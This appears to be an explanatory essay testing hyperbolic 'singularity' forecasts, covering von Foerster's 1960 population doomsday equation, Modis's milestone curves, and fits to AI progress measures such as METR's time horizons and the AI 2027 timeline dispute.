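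One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This is correct, but the curve's doubling time does not drop that low until 2025, so the objection did not count against the forecasts for earlier decades. The curve passes a stricter limit at the end of 2021, when its growth rate exceeds 20% a year. A population would grow at that rate if a fifth of all people were women of childbearing age, each of them had a baby every year, and nobody died.

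In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". For the next thirty years, anyone who checked only the population level against the forecast would have concluded that Dorn was wrong.

Von Foerster and his coauthors answered the same year with an article on the difference between projections and forecasts. A projection shows what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast also claims that they will. Demographers worked from assumptions about births and deaths, which von Foerster and his coauthors thought left out people's ability to communicate and so to enlarge their own resources.

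Later checks favoured von Foerster. The mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in July 1975, and Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) reports that the equation "stayed on track through 1973". But when Serrin asked, it was too early for either test to give a clear answer. The curve required growth of 1.84% a year for 1973, and actual growth averaged 1.8% a year between 1960 and 1976.

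Stuart Umpleby followed in September 1987 with an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. World population was still above the curve, as the title said, but for about a decade it had been growing more slowly than the curve required.

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve's forecasts were closer than many demographic projections. The curve also beat a projection from 1960, shown in the RPI slides, in which the population levels off around 1980, but the exponential baseline would have beaten that projection too.

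### A new fit with its pole in 2030

In 2025 the physicist Victor Yakovenko examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and again found a hyperbola, with a pole in 2030, close to the original date. He does not expect the population to become infinite. His hyperbola describes only the years from 1700 to 2000, a period he connects with the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, with a pole in 3130. If he is right, von Foerster's team was wrong to describe two thousand years of growth with a single law.

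After 2000 the population drops away from the hyperbola, so Yakovenko adds a term that prevents the pole. In simplified form, his curve is

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − time)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 dominates, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines instead of going to infinity.

Although 2030 is only a few years after 2026, it doesn't make the old forecast nearly right. The 1960 forecast was about the years after 1960, and it was badly wrong about the last three decades. A curve fitted after those decades can't change that. Yakovenko could also see where the hyperbola stopped working and end the fitted period there, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have done.

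His choice of 2030 for the pole also depends partly on the slowdown. He reports that poles in 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently too, but he rejects them because his added term can't then match the years after 2000. The choice therefore depends partly on the formula he uses to remove the pole. Without the added term, his hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion, and about 37 billion for 2023.

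Other formulas can also remove the pole, but they predict different futures. In 1996 the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a curve that levels off without falling. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza first expected the number of people added each year to peak in about 2007, then moved the date to 2000 after the peak had already happened. Willms replaced the doomsday equation with curves that approach an upper limit, but their five adjustable numbers make overfitting a risk.

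Yakovenko's peak is a new forecast, and early data do not favor it. His full formula gives 8.17 billion people for 2026, within 2% of the reported 8.3 billion. But it also requires growth to have slowed to about 0.4% a year. The reported figures for 2023 and 2026 imply roughly 1%, although they come from different sources and the World Bank's totals run slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects the population to keep growing until 2084 and peak at 10.3 billion. Yakovenko concludes that a delay of a decade or two would not matter, which makes his date much harder to refute.

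### When the date passed

By November 2026 the curve had been obviously wrong for at least fifteen years, so reaching the date did not test it. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) reported that a few people online joked that an outage of Microsoft's email program Outlook was the apocalypse. The article also noted that people in many countries now worry about having too few children.

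*Science* had marked the anniversary in October with a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Korotayev instead reads the pole as a sign that the old pattern was about to end.

The authors' practical advice has held up better than their curve. In 1960 they wanted the birth rate cut by about half and suggested heavy taxes on large families as one possible method. SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

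## What the milestone curves predicted after 1995

Events since 1995 can test the curves fitted to the Modis–Kurzweil list. The hyperbola with its pole in 2029 predicts four new milestones by December 2026, but Modis has counted one. His own exponential curve predicted infinitely many milestones by about 2021, while his S-shaped logistic curve predicted none until 2033.

### Two forecasts from one list

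Because Modis fitted both curves to milestone number, he had to convert the results into dates. Each curve predicts the complexity that a milestone adds, and in his units the interval that follows, in years, is almost exactly one divided by that complexity. The logistic gives the Internet milestone a complexity of 0.0265, for example, so the next milestone should come after 1/0.0265, or about 38 years. In 2022 Modis published these dates:

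| New milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In his original forecasts, made in 2002, Modis used nearly the same intervals but counted the first one from 2000, although the last milestone was in 1995. He therefore put the first three logistic dates at 2038, 2083 and 2152. Starting from 1995, as the later version does, is correct because an interval begins at a milestone.

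The exponential's intervals shrink so fast that all those after the 2021 milestone add up to seven or eight months, so its pole, the date the milestones converge on, fell in 2021 or 2022 and has passed. In 2002, using the later start, Modis got a date of 2026 and remarked that people still alive then would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". He thought this absurd and gave it as a reason to reject the curve. In 2012 he added that the exponential required more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century.

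He also preferred the logistic because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. A level of 30% means that if the exponential were true, random errors would produce a misfit at least this large 30% of the time. That is too often to justify rejecting the exponential, so the test rejected neither curve. The levels are not the probabilities that each curve is right.

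The logistic curve fits better than the exponential, with a chi-square of 20.2 against 28.3, and the gap is large enough to justify its one extra parameter. But the curves differ mainly in the last interval. After 1950, the exponential predicted a wait of 29 years until the next milestone and the logistic predicted 42, while the interval in the list is 45 years. A miss's effect on chi-square depends on the error assigned to that point, and Modis assigned the errors for the last hundred years arbitrarily because each of those milestones rested on a single date.

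Modis also looked for support for the logistic in Richard Coren's separate list of thirteen evolutionary transitions. A logistic fitted to that list peaked in about 1860, compared with 1990 for his own. He called the agreement exceptionally good, though partly luck. The 130-year difference is small compared with the age of the universe, but an error that large would make a forecast of 2033 useless.

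### The dates that the hyperbola implies

In 1995 there were 34 years left until Korotayev's pole. Dividing by his constant of 2.054 gives a wait of 16.6 years, so the next milestone should have come in about 2012. That left 17.4 years, which gives a wait of 8.5 years, and so on:

| New milestone | Wait, in years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6 | 2011.6 |
| Second | 8.5 | 2020.0 |
| Third | 4.4 | 2024.4 |
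| Fourth | 2.2 | 2026.6 |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 2027.8 |
| Sixth | 0.6 | 2028.4 |
| Seventh | 0.3 | 2028.7 |

The decimals only show how the dates crowd together, since the milestone of 1995 is itself uncertain by several years.

The first date is the easiest to test. The list's typical miss is about a fifth, so a milestone anywhere from 2009 to 2015 would have been a normal result. Even a miss as large as the worst on the list would put it in 2020. Someone who had found no milestone by then could reasonably have concluded that the curve no longer held.

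Missing milestones are consistent with Korotayev's view that the slowdown has already begun. But they are a problem for anyone who cites 2029 as the year when change will accelerate without limit, because the formula requires milestones at specific dates leading up to that year.

### Modis's verdicts from 2012 to 2026

In 2012, Modis was already calling the milestones predicted by the exponential curve overdue. In a January 2020 update, he listed three that the curve had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. He had seen none of them, and concluded that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

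By 2022 he had raised his count of missing milestones to five. He acknowledged many small advances since the 1990s but found none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This judgement is reasonable for the milestone due in 2009, because he had more than a decade to see its effects. It is much weaker for those due in 2020 and 2021, because he was preparing the update for a conference in September 2021.

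In the same paper he suggested that the logistic curve's 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI, which he dated to 2023, as a milestone comparable to the printing press and the Internet. It came ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted. He refitted the curve and moved the next milestone to 2050–2052. He expects it to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, some of which he had earlier suggested for 2033.

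He also changed the list. The new one has only 14 milestones and starts with the domestication of fire, which he now dates to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. He kept three of the original 13 sources, added 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he had checked and edited, and took a few suggestions from four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates. The three older sources date from around 2000 or earlier, so the entry for AI presumably came from ChatGPT, one of the scientists or Modis himself.

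These changes make the new fit a poor test of the old one in principle, since a forecaster should not alter the data while waiting for the result, but they probably made little difference in practice. Modis points out that the six most recent milestones largely determine his forecasts, and the oldest five of these have nearly the same dates in both lists. The forecast changed because of the new date, 2023.

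The latest paper, Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps the same curve and still places the next cluster at around 2050, but makes more cautious claims. Modis calls the method a "heuristic indicator" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. Modis also says the shortening of intervals has recently slowed. The last four intervals in the paper's table are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the shortening stopped during the twentieth century but resumed with AI.

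### What counting AI does to the curves

If AI in 2023 is the first milestone since 1995, the interval was 28 years, and we can compare all the forecasts with it. The last row is the simple baseline from the rolling-origin test.

| Forecast | Next milestone after 1995 | Error in years | Interval wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Hyperbola, pole in 2029 | 2012 | 11 | 1.7 |
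| Logistic | 2033 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Same interval as the last | 2040 | 17 | 1.6 |

The logistic comes closest, but one interval is very little evidence, and in years it beat the hyperbola by only one.

Modis thinks the new fit strengthens the case for a logistic curve. The new curve is about as wide as the old one, and AI still falls near its top, as he would expect if complexity is reaching its maximum in our time. He also sees a link with population. In his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and the complexity curve follows about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn needs before contributing anything new. He doesn't claim that this proves causation.

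But the 2002 curve also set a minimum interval between milestones, a stricter prediction than "we are near the top". A logistic has a maximum rate, and therefore a shortest possible interval, which was about 38 years on this curve. The AI milestone came after 28 years, which contradicts the curve unless the data are wrong. The refitted curve has a shortest interval of about 26 years.

The peak has also moved. In 2002 Modis put it at about 1990. In the new fit, it falls at milestone 13.7, between the Internet (13) and AI (14), which is about 2015 by the conversion he used in 2002. The peak has therefore moved about 25 years later in 23 years and is again close to the present. The link with population depends on this shift, because the old peak of 1990 came seven years before the population peak in his fit, not 25 years after it.

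AI's early arrival therefore forced Modis to adjust the logistic, and it does not support the idea of a coming slowdown. If he had kept the 2002 curve and restarted it from 2023, the next milestone would have been due 45 years later, in 2068. The refit made that date more than fifteen years earlier. But he never gave an error range for his original forecast of 2033, so nobody can say whether a ten-year miss refutes it.

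The hyperbola does worse. It predicted an interval that was too short by a factor of 1.7, a larger error than for any of the 26 intervals on the original list. With C held at 2.054, the actual interval of 28 years after 1995 implies a pole near 2053. Fitting all 27 intervals, with the exponent fixed at 1, moves the best pole from about 2027 to about 2043. A pole in 2029 is then close to the edge of the 95% range, so AI's arrival in 2023 is evidence against a 2029 pole but doesn't rule it out.

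If AI is not counted as a milestone, the result is even worse for 2029. The current interval has already lasted almost 32 years, which implies a pole no earlier than about 2060, and each further year without a milestone moves that earliest date back by two years.

### How the judge decides the result

Someone who wanted the 2029 pole to be right could find a milestone for each of the four dates the hyperbola implies. In 2012 biologists showed how to edit genes with CRISPR, and a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest began the boom in deep learning. The first mRNA vaccines came into use in 2020. AI models that reason step by step appeared in 2024, and Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

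The same method also gives a plausible event for each milestone that the exponential predicted, in about 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Smartphones spread from 2007 onwards, a rocket that had launched satellites into orbit landed upright in 2015, the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018, the vaccines came in 2020, and an AI system's predictions of protein structures became freely available in 2021. Yet the curve reached its pole by 2022 and no singularity occurred. Finding milestones that fit another curve is therefore not evidence for that curve, since a judge can also find them for one that has failed.

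Three judges could reasonably reach three different verdicts:

| Judge | New milestones by December 2026 | Hyperbola, pole in 2029 | Logistic of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks that nothing yet equals the Internet | None | Failed | Not yet due |
| Modis since 2025 | One, in 2023 | One of four | Ten years out |
| Wants 2029 to be right | Four | Confirmed | Failed |

All three would reject the exponential, because no choice of events can supply an infinite number of them.

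Judges who agree on the event can still disagree about its date. In 2025 Modis dated milestones by when society began to feel their effects, which gives 2023 for AI. Someone who dated the technical breakthrough instead could choose the image-recognition result of 2012. The interval after 1995 would then be 17 years, and with C at 2.054 the implied pole would be 2030 instead of 2053. The curve can therefore look almost perfect or badly wrong depending on which date is used for AI.

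Modis argues that we are unlikely to have missed a recent milestone, because people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, and of nuclear energy before it existed. He also thinks that the greatest milestones are not forgotten over time. He may be right, but his own view of AI changed quickly. In January 2020 he saw it as one part of a milestone still 13 years away, and by 2025 he considered it a milestone in its own right.

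### How to repair the test

In a better test, people who have published a curve would not judge which events count as milestones. A scientific academy could instead appoint a panel of, say, nine historians of science and technology from several countries. The panelists should not know which dates the curves predict, because someone who knew that a milestone was predicted for late 2027 might look harder for one in that year. The panel should keep the same members throughout, with a procedure for replacing any who leave.

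The panel would also need a fixed rule for what counts as a milestone. In 2025 Modis defined a "major" milestone as an event that appeared at least twice in his data, but under that rule adding more lists makes more events qualify, even if nothing new has happened. Comparing events with existing entries would be more stable. For example, an event could count if six of the nine members judged it at least as important as the least important milestone since 1775. The panel would date every event, including the old entries, in the same way, preferably by its first successful demonstration. It would also have to count events individually. Modis groups nearby dates into clusters, one of which combines 19 dates from around 1900, and this method could never detect milestones only months apart.

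A waiting period of ten years would give the panel time to see which events had lasting effects. It could immediately assess events up to 2016, a period that includes the first two dates predicted by the exponential curve and the first predicted by the hyperbola. It would have to wait until 2037 and 2038 to assess events of 2027 and 2028.

The forecasts for those years should go on record now. This table gives the number of new milestones that each curve expects from the start of 2027:

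| Forecast | By the end of 2027 | By the end of September 2028 | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, continued from 1995 | 1 | 3 | Late 2027 |
| Logistic, refitted in 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2050–2052 |
| Baseline: 28 years after AI | 0 | 0 | 2051 |

A defender of 2029 might instead accept AI as a milestone in 2023 and restart the hyperbola from there. The curve would then predict the next milestone at about the end of 2025 and others in 2027 and 2028. That version also needs recording now, because otherwise someone could choose between the two versions after seeing what happened.

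The test would be severe for the hyperbola, which predicts three great milestones in 21 months, a rate that would be extraordinary on any other view. If the panel found none, the hyperbola would have failed before the date of its pole. The same result would barely support the logistic, because the baseline also predicts no milestones before 2051. The logistic and the baseline differ noticeably only on the following milestone, which the baseline puts in 2079 and the logistic between 2085 and 2092.

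## Curves fitted to AI progress

Measurements of AI are a fairer test of a fitted curve than milestones are, because new data arrive every few weeks and nobody has to decide whether an event was important enough to count. By Modis's count, the Modis–Kurzweil list has gained one entry since 1995. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added measurements for five models to its best-known chart in February 2026 alone, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

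Somebody still has to choose which tasks to include in a test, which models to test and what scale to use for the results. Any of these choices can change the shape of a curve, and so whether it appears to have a pole. METR, for example, warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity to test them.

### Five measures and a Tuesday in 2034

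In early 2026, Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, found a pole in 2034, and included a countdown to it in milliseconds. The essay is satirical ("I am aware this is unhinged"), but its statistical point is sound.

The five measures were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys from a language model
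- the intervals between releases of leading models
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour posted on the research site arXiv over twelve months
- the share of code written by AI, for which he had only two data points

He gave each measure its own curve but made all five share a pole:

measure = k / (pole − time) + c

For each candidate pole, he found the k and c that best fitted each measure and added up the fitting errors. The total kept falling as he moved the pole later, so the best joint fit had its pole at infinity.

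This happens because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line. Suppose a measure rises from 0 to 1 in five years. A straight line would be at 0.5 after 2.5 years. A hyperbola would be at 0.33 if its pole came 10 years after the start, 0.47 if it came after 50 years, and 0.497 if it came after 500. When data rise steadily, the best fit therefore puts the pole in the last year the search allows. An analyst who searched up to 2050 would get 2050, and extending the search to 2100 would change the result to 2100.

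Pedersen therefore examined each measure separately and looked for a date at which R² peaked and then declined. Only the count of "emergent" papers had such a date. Removing that series moved the overall date to the edge of the search range, while removing any of the others left it unchanged. When a reader pointed out errors in three MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

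He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating. The claim about excitement rests on one series, which he chose from five after seeing which one curved toward a pole. The claim about machines depends heavily on the scales he used. MMLU scores and the share of code cannot exceed 100%, so neither could approach a pole however fast AI improved. He also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar to keep one very cheap model from dominating the fit, but a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line.

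Pedersen's curve for the number of papers goes to infinity in 2034, which he interprets as the date by which the present trend must break. Anyone can count papers every year, and the counts could depart from his curve long before then.

### METR's exponential was too slow

METR's chart is more useful for testing because it tracks one quantity with a published method. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on software and research tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results:

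chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

When a task's length equals the horizon, the chance of success is one half. b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish much sooner than people do.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, plotted the horizons of 11 leading models against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249. An exponential curve fitted the data with an R² of at least 0.96, while a hyperbola fitted poorly. The team decided against more flexible curves because 11 points would make overfitting likely.

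Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model on the original chart, in February 2025. It had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. That is 1.29 doublings at METR's rate, so the trend predicted a horizon of 146 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The table compares METR's measurements with the six-year trend and with a faster trend, doubling every 104 days, that Kwa and colleagues found using only models from 2024.

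| Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days | 146 minutes | 186 minutes |
| Doubling every 104 days | 370 minutes | 10 hours |
| METR's reading | 320 minutes | 12 hours |
| METR's error range | 170–729 minutes | 5–66 hours |

The six-year trend's predictions were too low by a factor of 2.2 in November and 3.9 in February, despite its excellent R². Even the fast end of its range, a doubling every 171 days, would have given only about four hours for February.

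METR changed its set of tasks between the forecast and these readings, but that does not explain why the forecast was too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives readings on both sets. On the old set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, compared with the 137 the trend predicted. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent readings by up to 20%. Lowering the November figure by the full 20% would still leave it at 256 minutes, far above the forecast.

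### A pole or a faster exponential?

The 104-day exponential, which has no pole, came close to both readings, so a trend that turns out to be too slow does not necessarily support a curve with a pole. However, the 104-day exponential was not METR's forecast. Kwa and colleagues warned that extrapolating from the 2024 models alone would not be robust, and it is easier to pick the better of two rates after seeing the results.

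The simplest hyperbola, C / (pole − time), has already failed. The horizon rose by a factor of 5.33 in the 273 days before Opus 4.5. A hyperbola that matches this rise reaches its pole 273/4.33, or 63, days after Opus 4.5, in late January 2026. Opus 4.6 came out days after that with a finite horizon. Curves that approach a pole more gradually are still possible.

METR found that the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling times would shrink in this way if progress followed a curve with a pole, but also if it had switched once, around 2024, from one exponential to a faster one, because the periods that start earlier include more of the slow years. To distinguish the two, METR would have to check whether doubling times keep shrinking after the supposed switch.

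Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

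The choice of a 50% success rate also affects how much progress appears. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that METR first measured the model's 50% horizon at a record 4 hours 49 minutes. But the tasks it could complete 80% of the time were only 27 minutes long, compared with 32 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, so someone following the 80% figure would have seen no progress that month. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth of the 50% horizon at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days, but includes the suggestion that measurement noise has inflated the latest readings.

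### Why readings above 16 hours cannot decide

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The forecasts soon exceed that limit. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, even a doubling every 212 days gives about 31 hours for 20 November, and a doubling every 104 days gives about 82 hours. Both figures are higher than the length of the longest task in the set, which takes a person at most 30 hours.

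METR also had only 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained its models on the public tasks, so the difference may just show how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

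A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

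A test that has become too easy can even produce a pole by itself. If a model solved every task on every attempt, a longer horizon would always fit its results better than a shorter one, so the best estimate would be infinite. The model's abilities would still be limited, but METR would have no tasks hard enough to show the limits.

METR has since added harder tasks, and published its new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes tasks that take people far longer and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. This is the best recent evidence on the shape of the curve, and it does not favour a pole, meaning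 a finite date at which the curve goes to infinity.

The exponential applies mainly to tasks that a computer can mark. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on this kind of judgement, progress on coding tasks may be of little use for predicting when AI could take over research.

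According to Newsroom America, an earlier METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Such feedback could produce a pole, but a single doubling of speed would only halve the doubling time. A pole would require the speed to keep rising as the systems improved.

### The same progress on another scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 154.7 in December 2025 and had been rising by about 15 points a year. A straight line continued at that rate gives 166 for September 2026, and the actual value was 167. The error equals less than one month of progress.

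A hyperbola with its pole at the start of 2029, also rising at 15 points a year in December, would have put the index at about 170 by September. The straight line's forecast was closer, but the two forecasts differed by less than four points after only nine months, so this is weak evidence against a 2029 pole.

METR's horizon grows exponentially while Epoch's index rises in a straight line, and both trends can hold for the same models. If the horizon doubles three times in a year and the index gains 15 points, each doubling corresponds to 5 points. The index then rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon.

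Another change of scale can produce a pole from perfectly steady progress. Suppose the best AI system solves 50% of the problems on a test and improves by ten percentage points a year. An analyst might report the share it solves, or how many problems it attempts for each one it fails:

| Year | Share of problems solved | Problems attempted per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 |
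| 2 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | no value |

The last column equals 10 / (5 − years), a hyperbola with a pole in year 5. The pole marks only the year when the system stops failing the test.

People can be counted, so doubling a population has a clear meaning, but doubling intelligence does not. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the hour of human work, but each extra hour may not add the same difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, its measured horizon would rise unusually fast between 2 and 30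 minutes.

Differences between kinds of work matter less for the date of the pole. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If that ratio stayed constant, both horizons would have the same doubling time, and any pole would fall on the same date. Each kind of work needs its own forecast if the ratio changes.

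### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The project supported it with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version of the forecast extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached a chosen threshold. The two main forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

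In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined this curve. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explained, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. All of them together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the curve is

horizon = 15 minutes / (1 − months / 45)^6.6

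This curve reaches an infinite horizon around the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon. Even an AI system that could manage only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would have an infinite horizon 45 months later.

titotal accepts that someone could use such a curve as an approximation over a short period, and the forecast did stop using it at the threshold. The dispute is over whether there was a good reason to choose it. The AI 2027 authors argued that moving from one-week to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than moving from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

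The critique also compares two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well. Both grow faster than an exponential and have three adjustable numbers, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. As with the milestone fits, the past data are not enough to choose between them.

The authors agreed to correct several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that publishing even a flawed model lets others see and criticise the reasoning. One of them, Eli Lifland, had revised the model before the critique came out. He let the 10% figure vary and moved his median date for superhuman coders to 2030. He also thought there was about a 90% chance that each doubling would eventually be shorter than the last, though often only after a delay, for which titotal saw no justification.

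*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a forecasting model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. Later data are a better test, because both sides made their arguments before seeing them. A calculation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025 gives:

| 80% horizon | November 2025 | February 2026 |
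|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 curve | 65 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Exponential, doubling every 213 days | 36 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Best METR reading | 32 minutes | A little over an hour |

The AI 2027 curve was about twice as high as the November reading, while METR's exponential was close to it. The February reading was between the two. METR's correction in March raised 80% horizons, so the November figure is probably somewhat low. But the full AI 2027 model also includes a speed-up from AI-assisted research, which would have raised its forecasts. The 80% results therefore count against this curve, at least for its first year, even though the 50% horizon was growing faster than METR had expected.

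In November 2026, Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the result does not refute the trend on METR's own tests, but it is strong evidence against using that trend to forecast what AI will do in a workplace.

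### A forecast that names its own failures

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey complains that METR never said which results would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. The complaint is partly fair, because when the six-year rate proved too slow, METR and its readers could switch to a faster one and keep the exponential. But METR had published a number for the original rate, so readers could see that it had failed.

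Runchey proposes fitting Sornette's bubble formula to the logarithm of METR's horizon. A forecaster who did so might put the critical time between 2028 and 2030, and would be wrong if no change came by then. The formula could also fail earlier if the data didn't show the increasingly rapid oscillations it predicts, or if the exponent m fell outside the range of 0 to 1, in which case the growth wouldn't count as an approach to a critical time. Runchey suggests that AI companies could produce such oscillations by alternating between racing to release models and pausing to raise money or review safety.

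He did not fit the formula, because METR's series is too short to determine seven adjustable numbers. Instead, he made a kind of commitment that few people who write about singularities make, promising to drop the idea for this measure if a competent analyst fitted the formula within a year and found m outside the range or no significant oscillations.

The proposal still needs a definition of what changes at the critical time. Runchey says the horizon stops being a finite, meaningful number then, but in his formula, with m between 0 and 1, the horizon stays finite and only its growth rate becomes infinite. A forecaster would therefore have to say how fast the horizon must be growing by 2030, and METR would need tasks long enough to measure that growth.
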